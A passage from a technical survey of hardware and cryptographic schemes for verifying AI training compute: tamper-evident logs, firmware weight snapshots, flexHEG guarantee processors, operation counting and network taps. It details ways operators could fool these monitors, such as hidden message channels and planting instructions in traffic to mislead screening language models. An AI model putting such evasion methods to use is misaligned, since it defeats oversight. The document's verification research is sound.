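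A counter records the order of the entries but not their dates, and an operator can set an ordinary server's clock to any time. The security chip therefore needs its own protected clock or signed timestamps from an outside service. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's description of a photo authentication system that uses two timestamps. The phone regularly requests a signed timestamp, on average every 15 minutes worldwide, and keeps the most recent one to set the earliest time the next photo could have been taken. After taking the photo, it requests another, which sets the latest possible time.

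An outside service could timestamp and sign a hash of each new training log entry, which would show that the entry existed by that time. An operator who wanted to fake a training history would then have to write it during the supposed run.

### An operator who shows two versions

An operator could also keep two logs, one with run 18 for its own government and one without it for a foreign inspector. Both logs would pass inclusion and consistency proofs, because each proof concerns only one log. The two recipients can detect the deception by comparing the roots they received for the same number of entries.

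Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange roots through a gossip protocol, in which computers pass on what they have received, or that the log's keeper post each root publicly. Every root must be checked by at least one auditor, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. If all the witnesses are companies under the operator's government, they give a foreign verifier little extra assurance.

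The verifier can also publish two different signed roots for the same number of entries as evidence of cheating, much like the proof in *Calling Out Cheaters*. A security chip with a counter can make this cheating harder by signing only one root for each number of entries, so an operator would have to extract the key to produce a second signature.

### An operator who never logs a run

A tamper-evident log does not reveal a training run that was never entered, because the other entries are unaltered, the log only grows, and all the witnesses agree on the same incomplete record. Crosby and Wallach avoid this problem by assuming that clients submit events correctly. A client can then demand proof that the log's keeper has included its event. An AI company trains the model, writes the entries and keeps the log itself, so no outside client notices a missing entry.

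One solution to missing log entries is to make unlogged events useless. Under Certificate Transparency, browsers are meant to reject certificates that don't appear in a log, so a certificate authority gains nothing by leaving one out. This is harder to do for training runs because a developer can use the finished model privately, without anyone else having to accept it.

Alternatively, hardware outside the operator's control could write the entries. Each chip could also sign an entry when idle, so that a chip doing unlogged work would have to leave either a gap in the log or a false idle entry. This works only for chips on the verifier's list, not for those in a hidden data centre.

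### Shavit's snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes making the accelerator's firmware record training runs. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy the model weights from the chip's memory to the operator's storage and hash the copy. It would either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip couldn't resume work until the server confirmed receipt. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

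A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a fragment of the weights. To interpret it, the verifier needs the training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). The operator keeps the transcript and gives the verifier only hashes of it. For an audit, the operator loads the transcript into a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks the transcript against the hashes and retrains a few segments, each from one checkpoint to the next. The results should be close to the stored weights but not identical, because small hardware effects make repeated runs diverge.

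The proposal's weakest point is that an operator could forge the transcript. The operator might falsely claim that a snapshot shows a model's random starting weights, or present one long run as several short ones. Shavit suggests generating the starting weights from a short number by a known method, so that the verifier can recreate them. The firmware could also log a hash of the settings and data before training begins, when the operator can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. It isn't clear how to log the data in advance for reinforcement learning, where the model can generate its own data during training. This gap probably matters more now than in 2023, because developers rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. Other researchers had already found ways to fool the earlier audit method that Shavit built on, and he left a provably secure version as an open problem.

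Inspectors would still have to examine some chips, to read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s passes a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations and then performs the same number again over the following year. Only snapshots taken after the limit is passed are evidence of a violation, because earlier ones look the same as those from a legal run. At full speed, the operations beyond the limit would occupy about 4,030 chips, or 4 per cent, for the year. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those chips will have taken at least one in any 30-day period. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.8 per cent chance of holding evidence, and 60 inspections spread over the year give a 90 per cent chance of finding some.

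Smaller runs need far more inspections:

| Limit, in operations | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that if chips were three times as fast as the H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere among 10 million chips would take 232,000 inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year; the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. These estimates assume that inspectors recognise any tampered chip they inspect, but the record of seals gives some reason to doubt this.

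The hashes take up almost no space. A fleet of 100,000 chips would produce 10,000 hashes a day, or 320 KB. The snapshots are much larger. If each one took 10 GB (an invented figure), a month's snapshots would fill 3 petabytes, and each checkpoint in the transcripts could add terabytes. The operator also loses time when chips pause and has to pay for some retraining. Shavit expected the total overhead to grow in proportion to the operator's compute and thought 1 per cent would be much easier to accept than 20 per cent. The paper gives no measured overhead because it describes a design rather than a prototype.

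The logs could also be incomplete. Accelerators do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish it from training. He would therefore let operators exempt some chips, so the guarantee covers only the chips they agree to have monitored. An operator could also run old firmware that lacks logging and update it shortly before an inspection. To prevent this, the chips would have to reject old versions and attest to the update well before the inspection.

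### Records of updates and answers

Some simpler designs have working prototypes. *AuditableLLM* (2025) describes a hash chain for changes to a model. Each record contains an identifier, a description of the update, a hash of the change in the model's parameters, the time and the previous chain value. The chain value after update *t* is

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ || H(description || hash of the change || time)).

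The researchers tested it with a 1-billion-parameter model on one ordinary graphics card. Logging added 3.4 milliseconds to each training step, a slowdown of 5.7 per cent. Each record took about 611 bytes, or 153 after compression, and checking 1,000 records took 0.04 seconds. They also ran 20 trials each of deleting, reordering and corrupting records, and the checker detected the tampering every time.

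The perfect detection rate confirms that the software works but adds little to what the mathematics already guarantees. An operator who held the only copy of the log could still delete a record and recalculate the whole chain. The speed results come from training a small add-on while leaving the main model unchanged. Hashing accounted for 97 per cent of the added time, so updates to every parameter of a large model could take much longer to log. *AuditableLLM* assumes a provider who carries out updates correctly but might later hide or change the records. It explicitly excludes one who trains a model in secret and then fabricates a complete, consistent history. Preventing that would require trusted timestamps, secure hardware or a link to the actual computation, as in Shavit's proposal.

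*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the same approach to deployment and monitoring, and includes a Python prototype that collects all these events in one log. It leaves open whether such a log changes how developers behave.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) applies tamper-evident records to the case where a customer suspects that a provider has swapped the model. The provider first publishes a hash of the model it claims to use. While answering a question, it records the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and it sends the customer a cryptographic commitment to those scores with the answer. An auditor poses as a customer, receives an answer, then immediately reveals its identity and demands proof that the committed scores came from the model with the published hash.

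This arrangement largely solves the omission problem, because the auditor already holds the answer and the commitment, and would notice if the provider failed to send a commitment. The records take about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models, so a service producing a billion tokens a day would generate about 1 TB of records daily. The provider may not need to keep them for long if auditors demand them immediately.

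### Public logs of server software

Users' devices refuse to send data to Private Cloud Compute servers running software that isn't in Apple's public log, so Apple would gain nothing by leaving a version out. In its announcement post, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to publish each production version within 90 days of logging its measurements, or sooner if an update becomes available. Researchers may have to wait up to 90 days to examine software that is already handling users' data. But Apple can't publish a different version instead, because its hash wouldn't match the log entry.

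This log grows with the number of software versions, not the number of requests, so storing it should cost very little. The main expense is the time skilled researchers spend looking for flaws in the software. Apple's research tools also let outsiders check the log's consistency, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

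In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and Nvidia's GPUs. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps an append-only log of all the Google hardware involved. Software components that an attacker could use to steal users' data depend on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a dishonest vendor would need another vendor's help to vouch for altered software.

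A software log is only as informative as the measurements in it. According to thespacelab.tv's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026), a flaw that Apple has since fixed suggested that the attestation did not cover some server settings, though nobody reported a breach of live servers.

### What the hashes reveal

An operator can safely give a verifier the hash of a weight snapshot because nobody could guess the snapshot's contents. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a fragment with a million weights would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values. The operator shows the snapshot itself only inside the trusted cluster, so the verifier never takes a copy away.

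Training settings are much easier to guess. If there are 1,000 plausible learning rates, 100 batch sizes and 1,000 model shapes, a computer that makes a million guesses a second can try all 100 million combinations in 100 seconds. As with compute figures, adding a long random value before hashing prevents this. Every entry in a Merkle tree needs its own random value, because an inclusion proof for one entry also contains the hash of its neighbour.

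Identical files also have identical hashes. A verifier who sees the same dataset hash in two companies' logs learns that they trained on the same data, and a verifier who has hashed all the public models can recognise any that an operator uses. Random values hide these matches too.

They don't hide the number of entries or their timing, which could reveal when a developer began a large run and how often it restarted. The records in *AuditableLLM* also contain descriptions, such as the type of update and the reason for it, which an operator may need to encrypt. Signatures can reveal which chips worked on which job. Tsai reports that Apple's photo system avoids a similar problem by having a central service sign the finished image, so the public can't link two photos from the same camera. A log of AI chips could use a similar service, but the verifier would then have to trust the service to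 check each chip's signature correctly.

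## Monitoring hardware built into or attached to the accelerator

A signed list of the software that started on an accelerator doesn't show what the accelerator then computed. Shavit's snapshots of the weights would provide some evidence of that computation, but they rely on the accelerator's firmware, which the manufacturer controls and few outsiders can inspect. A second, much simpler processor placed next to the accelerator could monitor its work instead.

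### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed plan of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which the AI researcher David Dalrymple developed. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described a secure processor that would check an accelerator's instructions before they could run. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, published a broader version in a three-part series for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

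One design puts the accelerator and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. Inside the enclosure, it checks the workload against a rule and signs a short statement of the result, so the operator doesn't have to reveal the code or data. Because the guarantee processor is small and doesn't need to be fast, its designers could publish its full design without revealing an accelerator maker's trade secrets. Outsiders would still need a way to check the finished chip.

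The guarantee processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. Verification and enforcement can use much of the same hardware, but enforcement gives whoever writes the rules far more power.

### What the processor could measure

Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of data that a guarantee processor could use. These kinds differ in how much they reveal and in what an operator would have to do to falsify them.

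| Data | What it could reveal | How an operator might falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | The model's architecture, weights and intermediate results | Intercept the reads on their way through other components |
| Instructions | The type of calculation | Alter the accelerator so that it doesn't follow them |
| Network traffic | How accelerators combine their work | Add a link that the processor can't see |
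| Performance counters | Numbers of operations and memory accesses | Alter the firmware that reports them |
| Power use | Roughly how hard the chip is working | Change the wiring or the sensor, or run different work with a similar power use |

Memory is the most informative source, but a plug-in device would have to read it through PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might feed false data into those reads. A single accelerator's work is hard to interpret because nearly every AI workload consists of matrix multiplications. Only network traffic shows which multiplications belong to the same training run.

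Power draw is difficult to fake without physical changes, since the arithmetic needs energy, but it is also hard to interpret. Singhania, Aga and Ibrahim (2024), in *Methodology for Fine-Grain GPU Power Visibility and Insights*, explain that many computations on AMD's GPUs finish within a millisecond or so, too fast for ordinary power readings to separate them. The Accelerated Computing research group at Leiden University uses a faster open-source sensor, PowerSensor3, which intercepts a GPU's power cables. The group also had to modify the cards that connect the GPUs to the main board, because a GPU draws some of its power through its slot. It uses the sensor for research on energy use, where nobody is trying to falsify the readings. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but give no test results.

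Comparing readings from several sources makes cheating harder because the operator has to keep the false readings consistent. Some data from ordinary use suggest that such comparisons could work. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, recorded data from 208 H100s once a minute for four weeks. Power use followed the GPUs' hardware counters more closely than it followed the utilisation figures from Nvidia's standard monitoring tool. But the power readings also came from the GPUs, so someone who controlled the firmware could alter them and the counters together. A verifier would want power readings from a separate sensor inside the enclosure.

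### From measurements to a claim

The simplest approach is to log everything and let an auditor read it, but this reveals what the operator wants to protect. An automatic classifier could instead search the measurements for patterns typical of particular workloads, such as reinforcement learning. The classifier would sometimes be wrong, and a developer whose legitimate work triggers an alarm may not want to reveal that work to show that the alarm was false. An operator with a copy of the classifier could also adjust a forbidden workload until it passes. Petrie and Aarne suggest periodically running an improved classifier on old logs, so that a cheater could never be sure of having escaped detection.

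They consider a third approach the most promising for ambitious research. The developer declares each operation to the guarantee processor as it happens, such as "multiply these two blocks of memory and store the result here". The processor assembles the declarations into a compute graph, a record of the steps that produced each block of data, and checks the graph against the rules. A developer could instead declare the whole graph before starting, but this doesn't suit mixture-of-experts models, where the data determine which parts of the model process each token.

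The declarations might be false, so the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the computing power of one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell chip, which would let it recheck about 0.5 per cent of the work. At that rate, it would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 574 false results. A large training run involves far more than 574 operations. But recalculation only tests work the operator has declared. An accelerator that gave correct results for a declared job and ran a secret one in the gaps would pass, so the verifier also needs to account for the accelerator's time, power or total operations.

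The size of the record may be a bigger problem than Petrie and Aarne suggest. They assume that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels a second (small programs that each do one piece of work, such as a matrix multiplication) and that each takes 1 KB to describe. 100,000 accelerators would then add 1 GB to the record every second. Ten a second looks far too low given the times that Singhania and colleagues report. In Asad and Grunseid's speed tests, a B200 started about 41,000 pieces of work a second. At 1 KB each, that is 41 MB a second from one accelerator, about 4,000 times the original estimate. The same sequence repeats for every token, so a log could probably store it once and count the repetitions. Even so, no single guarantee processor could hold the graph for a large cluster, so several would have to divide the checking between them.

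Cryptography can already prove what a model computed without monitoring hardware, but this takes a great deal of extra computation. Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare built FlashProve, which produces a proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took up about 19 MB, and checking it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The overhead was about 72 times per GPU compared with running the model normally. A provider might accept that for occasional spot checks, but probably not for all its traffic. A proof about one reply also doesn't show what else the GPUs were used for.

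### Four ways to add monitoring

| Change | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A program in an enclave on the host's CPU records the workload | The operator can run other software instead; the enclave may not withstand physical attack |
| Firmware | An update reprograms processors already in the accelerator | The component's manufacturer has to sign the update; outsiders can't easily audit a proprietary chip |
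| Retrofit | A new device plugs in, or replaces an existing part | An attacker may be able to separate it from the accelerator |
| Integration | The guarantee processor is part of the accelerator's chip or board | Needs the manufacturer's help and doesn't cover existing accelerators |

Software is the quickest option to deploy. In EQTY Lab's method, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software that started and a temporary key, which then signs all code and data loaded for training. An auditor with the full logs can confirm that a particular run happened as claimed. This may be enough for a domestic regulator, because a company would struggle to hide a large effort to break the enclaves. However, the method can't stop the company from using the same accelerators without the recording software.

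Firmware could monitor more because GPUs already contain suitable processors. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU for management and security, and one system that uses them has full access to the rest of the GPU, including the memory controllers. Monitoring code running there would be much harder to deceive than a plug-in device. An attacker with physical access might still load altered firmware by disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature, although many chips have defences against this.

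A retrofitted device could go into a spare PCIe slot or replace the module that manages the server. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, that module is a separate part that an operator can swap without changing the main board. It can already read the board's power use, and the accelerators' speed doesn't depend on it. But neither position is on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed the device false readings.

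Building monitoring hardware into the accelerator gives the best security, but it would take a long time to reach most accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Using figures from Epoch AI, they estimate that older accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too slow for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Until then, an operator could do forbidden work on older accelerators.

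### The interlock

An interlock is a guarantee processor, or a part that it controls, placed directly on the accelerator's data path. If all data and instructions have to pass through the interlock, the operator can't send it one workload and the accelerator another. Its designers don't need to know or trust what happens inside the accelerator, so they could adapt the interlock to a new accelerator more quickly. But the interlock has to process data as fast as the links carry it, so it may need an upgrade whenever the links get faster.

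How fast monitoring hardware must be depends on which connection it monitors. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB a second with its high-bandwidth memory, 900 GB a second with neighbouring GPUs over NVLink, and 128 GB a second over PCIe, which leads to the wider network. For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favour the slowest route, and would replace or reprogram the server's network interface controller. Modern controllers already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits and handle up to 100 GB a second. Amazon uses its own controllers as a security boundary between customers and installs them in NVL72 systems.

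Only part of the traffic passes through a controller in this position. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, and only messages that leave the rack reach the network controllers. An interlock there could monitor a training run across thousands of accelerators, but it would observe little of a job that fits in one rack. It could also read the GPUs' memory, but those reads have the same weakness as a plug-in card's. The large cloud firms would also have to replace their customised network equipment, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be possible but costly.

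The interlocks could also control which accelerators work together:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its recipients, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for approval.
3. It generates a random session key, encrypts the key separately for each recipient and sends it.
4. It encrypts all outgoing data with the session key, and the recipients use their copies to decrypt it.

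An accelerator outside the declared group can't read the data, so a rule could limit a training run to 1,000 accelerators even if the building holds 50,000. Each sender uses a single key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators at once. But someone who breaks into one recipient gets a key that can also forge messages from that sender. To limit the damage, the sender can occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with a private key that it never shares.

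### How much the encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the work involved by comparing it with the arithmetic that an H100 can do. AES-256, a standard cipher, needs roughly 50 operations per byte, and confirming that nobody has changed the data adds half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The share needed for encryption is therefore

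bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Traffic | Data per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5 per cent |
| NVLink | 900 GB | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3 per cent |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 TB | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11 per cent |

The PCIe formula in their report reuses the memory bandwidth of 3 TB a second, which would give 11 per cent again. Their stated result of 0.5 per cent matches 128 GB a second, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

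These shares roughly indicate the extra computing power, energy and board space needed, but don't predict how much a workload would slow down. Dedicated circuits could do the job more efficiently, and can do most of the cipher's computation before the data arrive. But encryption can also reduce a link's bandwidth, as it did in the Blackwell tests.

Encrypting memory traffic will probably become harder. *Accelerate AI Workloads with Rambus HBM4E Memory Controller* (Cox, 2026) reports that an accelerator with eight of the coming HBM4E memory devices would have over 32 TB a second of bandwidth. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting all of it would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, more than an H100 can perform. Accelerators with this memory will be faster too, but they would have to be almost 11 times as fast as an H100 to keep encryption's share of their operations at 11 per cent.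 An enclosure that contains the memory avoids this extra computation, because the traffic doesn't leave it.

A less demanding option for network links is to authenticate only a secret random sample of the data. If the recipient checked 2 per cent of blocks (an invented figure), an attacker who altered 100 blocks would have an 87 per cent chance of being caught. The data would no longer be confidential, though. An attacker who needed to change only one block would also usually succeed, so the system could always check the most important messages, such as those that carry the FLOP count.

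### Counting operations across three accelerators

Ordinary accounts of compute depend on the operator's description of the work. A developer could claim that 80 per cent of a data centre answers users' questions and 20 per cent trains a model, when the whole site is training one model. It could also report one long run as several shorter ones, as is possible with Shavit's transcripts. Petrie and Aarne instead propose attaching a count of operations to the data, so that every result carries a record of all the operations that could have contributed to it.

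Each accelerator restarts to clear its memory, and its interlock begins a new session with a count of zero. The interlock keeps a log with an entry for every accelerator whose work may have influenced its data, and it attaches this log to everything it sends. When a message arrives, the interlock adds any accelerators missing from its log. For those already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

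Suppose three accelerators, A, B and C, work on the same model. Each row of the table shows their logs after the step is complete.

| Step | Log at A | Log at B | Log at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B and C | A 2,000 | A 2,000 | A 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 and sends the result to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000 |
| A performs 700 more and sends the result to C | A 2,700, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,700, B 1,000 |
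| C performs 500 and sends the result to B | A 2,700, B 1,000 | A 2,700, B 1,000, C 500 | A 2,700, B 1,000, C 500 |

The final log at B adds up to 4,200 operations, the total the three accelerators performed. Separate entries prevent double counting. If each interlock kept only a running total and added every total it received, A would count its own first 2,000 operations again when B's result came back, and B's total would be 11,200 by the last step.

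In the third step, C receives a count of 2,700 for A when it already has 2,000. The new count includes the old one, so C keeps the higher count instead of adding them to get 4,700. Keeping the higher count also prevents a delayed message with an old count from lowering a newer one.

The log gives an upper limit on the work an accelerator put into the data it sent, because it includes everything the accelerator did earlier in the session, even unrelated work. But it can miss work done by other accelerators. If several accelerators generate 100 practice solutions for reinforcement learning and only the best is sent on, the log omits the work of those that sent nothing. The interlock also needs a reliable count of its own accelerator's operations. It could take this from performance counters, instructions or power use, but an operator might falsify any of these.

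For a million accelerators, the log would take up about 30 MB. That adds 3 per cent to a 1 GB transfer but 300 per cent to a 10 MB message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of accelerators.

Data from outside the cluster create a more serious loophole. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train a model up to the limit, save the weights, restart the accelerators and load the weights as if they were training data. The new session's count would start from zero, although the model had already used 10²⁶ operations.

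To prevent this, the interlock logs the amount and hash of all outside data. An auditor could inspect the data, for example to confirm that people wrote it, and sign the same hash. A dataset written by an earlier model can pass on some of what that model learned, but human authorship is difficult to confirm now that models produce so much text. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded at least three months earlier. Reaching 10²⁷ operations in ten stages would then involve nine waits, or 27 months (the report counts ten waits and gives 30 months). A delay of a few seconds might stop separate clusters from secretly training one model together, because they need to exchange data constantly. Small amounts of unexplained data, such as users' questions, could enter without delay if the log kept a running total.

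### Monitoring from the memory or the accelerator itself

A network interlock gives little visibility into what happens inside a server. *Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the guarantee processor underneath the accelerator's stacks of high-bandwidth memory, as a small open-source chip or chiplet. Data moving between the memory and the accelerator would pass through or near it, so it could observe the data directly without relying on reads through other components.

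The chiplet could take snapshots of the memory, record GPU instructions or recalculate random parts of the declared work. Petrie argues that this wouldn't require trusting the main accelerator chip. Since leading accelerators use the same memory standard, one design could work with several of them, and its position under the memory stack would make it hard to reach. However, it couldn't be added to a finished accelerator. It would also have to handle data at the memory's full speed, so it could examine only a sample. The proposal describes no test of a working chiplet.

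Baker and colleagues consider putting the monitoring into the accelerator itself, with hardware-backed workload certificates. Secure boot would ensure that approved system software controls the chip. That software can access the chip's instructions and memory, so it could log traces of the chip's activity for confidential analysis. The resulting certificate would cover the computation as well as the software the chip booted.

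This approach might leave the smallest margin of error of any method Baker and colleagues examined, but they list a basic step as unsolved. The system software has to recognise the workload's code and find the model and data in memory, even if the operator has disguised them. An operator could split a model's weights into pieces and label them as intermediate results. Untrusted suppliers are another reason to prefer a separate monitoring device. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get round both on-chip and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress on these problems.

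### Who controls the rules

From early on, the flexHEG proposal was meant to do more than verify. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) aimed for "genuinely multilateral control over frontier AI technology". In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) gave an example of such control in which advanced AI agents might need a tradable licence to run, with only 50,000 licences in the world. Hardware capable of enforcing this could also let a government shut down a rival's AI industry or favour its own companies.

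Dalrymple therefore wants firm limits on what the hardware can do. It must not give any authority a hidden way to read the owner's data, whatever updates it later receives. It may block computations, but only under policies the owner can see. It should also work without sending any information out, for example by receiving updates through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

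Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which the guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* parties have signed it, each with its own key. The processor hashes the update, checks every signature against its list of authorised signers, and counts each signer once. Changing the whole system could require more signatures than adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update can also change the list of signers or the value of *k*, so an arrangement that began with one country could later admit others.

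A higher *k* makes it harder to impose an update on parties that object, but easier to block one. With five parties and *k* = 3, any three can impose a rule on the other two. With *k* = 5, every update needs unanimous agreement, so any one party can block it. In general, any *n* − *k* + 1 of the *n* parties can block an update.

Blocking updates becomes much more powerful if updates are compulsory. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could stop the accelerator if it hasn't installed an update for three months. With *k* = 5, one party could then shut down everybody's accelerators by refusing to sign. A shorter interval would make the shutdown happen sooner. Dalrymple mentions policy updates as often as every ten minutes, so that the system could respond to an AI emergency.

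One safeguard is a minimum set of permitted uses that no later update can remove. For example, accelerators could keep working at reduced speed even if the parties failed to agree. A generous minimum leaves the system little power to enforce rules, while one that permits very little hardly protects anyone. A security flaw in the permanent part could also be fixed only with the users' cooperation.

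Voting doesn't help if an attacker steals enough signing keys, or if someone hid a flaw in the hardware before the voting began. Petrie and Aarne consider the possibility that a state could use such a flaw to sabotage a rival's accelerators, by shutting them down or introducing subtle errors that hold back the rival's research. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) therefore want an international body to oversee production as well as design. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification mechanism that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

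Verification alone needs much less authority over the accelerator. Operators could install updates voluntarily, because each signed statement would identify the rules it was based on, and a verifier could reject statements based on outdated rules. The monitor also wouldn't have to sit on the data path. A device that receives only a copy of the traffic cannot block the accelerator, however many parties sign an order to do so, but the verifier then needs another way to check that the copy is complete.

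## Monitoring from outside with off-the-shelf parts

A network tap copies the traffic on a network link. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep precise records of trading, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 in Frankfurt. Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes using the same equipment on AI servers, which would require no new chip or change to the accelerators. Taps would record what enters and leaves a group of servers, and auditors would later check random samples of the record. The design is untested, and some of its parts have not been built. Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections.

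### One request from capture to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. The model runs in a pod, a group of a few hundred accelerators that exchange data freely among themselves but can communicate outside the pod only through tapped links.

1. The request enters the pod and the answer leaves it. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the link, such as file transfers and administrators' commands.
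2. The tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets. It doesn't look for the point where one request ends and another begins, so its circuits can be very simple and need no software.
3. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier, which commits the operator to that traffic without revealing it.
4. The operator keeps the plaintext and a manifest, a list of which hashes cover which requests.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them as a challenge to an isolated room in the operator's building.
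6. The operator supplies the traffic behind those hashes, together with the model and settings it used.
7. Computers in the room confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, piece the request together and run the model again. If they get the same answer, a program screens the request and answer for forbidden uses.
8. The room releases a short verdict. If nothing is wrong, this may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. Otherwise it identifies the hashes of the suspicious data.

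The groups of packets rarely match whole requests. If each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers take 120 and 70 packets, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second. The operator then has to bring both conversations to the room.

The screening in step 7 requires the most judgement. Comparing a model with an approved list is easy, but recognising a forbidden use is harder, so Cankaya expects language models to do much of that work. An operator could try to mislead them by planting instructions in the traffic, but the verifier can screen old records again with better software, as it can with a guarantee processor's logs.

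### How each side checks the other's devices

The tap handles the operator's confidential traffic, and the verifier relies on it for accurate hashes. Cankaya considers it nearly impossible for two rival states to trust the same chip, so the design lets each side check the other's devices instead.

The main component is an optical splitter, which divides the light in one fibre between two. The simplest kind consists of fibres with their glass cores fused together. It has no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

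A splitter on the tap's outgoing link gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator also has the original traffic, so it can recompute every hash and notice any extra data. But the tap could hide a message in the exact timing or wavelength of its light pulses. The operator therefore adds a repeater, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back and sends the hashes on at times the tap can't control. Since a dishonest operator could use the repeater to change the hashes, another splitter sends a copy of the repeater's output back to the verifier's equipment for comparison.

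Challenges enter the audit room through a one-way link called a data diode. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The operator can watch the link through splitters to confirm that nothing travels backwards.

The room contains at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the sets receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the room unless they agree.

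Each set still needs a fast accelerator to run a large model, and such accelerators are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. A small, simple processor therefore sends the accelerator the inputs, withholds the recorded answer, and then compares that answer with the accelerator's result. If the operator claims that a calculation gave 4,817, a compromised accelerator with access to that number could return it without doing any work. If it receives only the inputs, it has to perform the calculation. This works only if the claimed answer can't reach the accelerator some other way, which is one reason to isolate the room.

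### Messages hidden in ordinary traffic

An operator could run forbidden work and smuggle the results out in traffic that looks legitimate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that combines a tap with an "active warden", a device that rewrites any part of a packet the sender could choose freely.

For example, a sender can hide data in the port number that every internet connection has. Choosing between 5000 and 5001 sends one bit per connection, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections a second. The warden prevents this by replacing the port with a random number. Whoever chose that number could also hide a message in it, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the warden combines the two so that neither side can steer the result alone. If one side picks the bits 0110 and the other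 picks 1100, the result is 1010, with a 1 wherever the two differ. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

This Oxford paper contains estimates and a Python simulation, but no hardware experiment. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Researchers at Rice University had already built a warden for 100-gigabit links from a programmable switch, but they assumed everyone trusted its owner.

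Hashing seems easier. In the paper's worst case, 100,000 Hopper GPUs produce 200 million tokens a second and send each one in its own 200-byte message, or 40 GB a second in total. Twelve hashing circuits could handle about 51 GB a second and would fill around 13 per cent of a $4,000 FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture.

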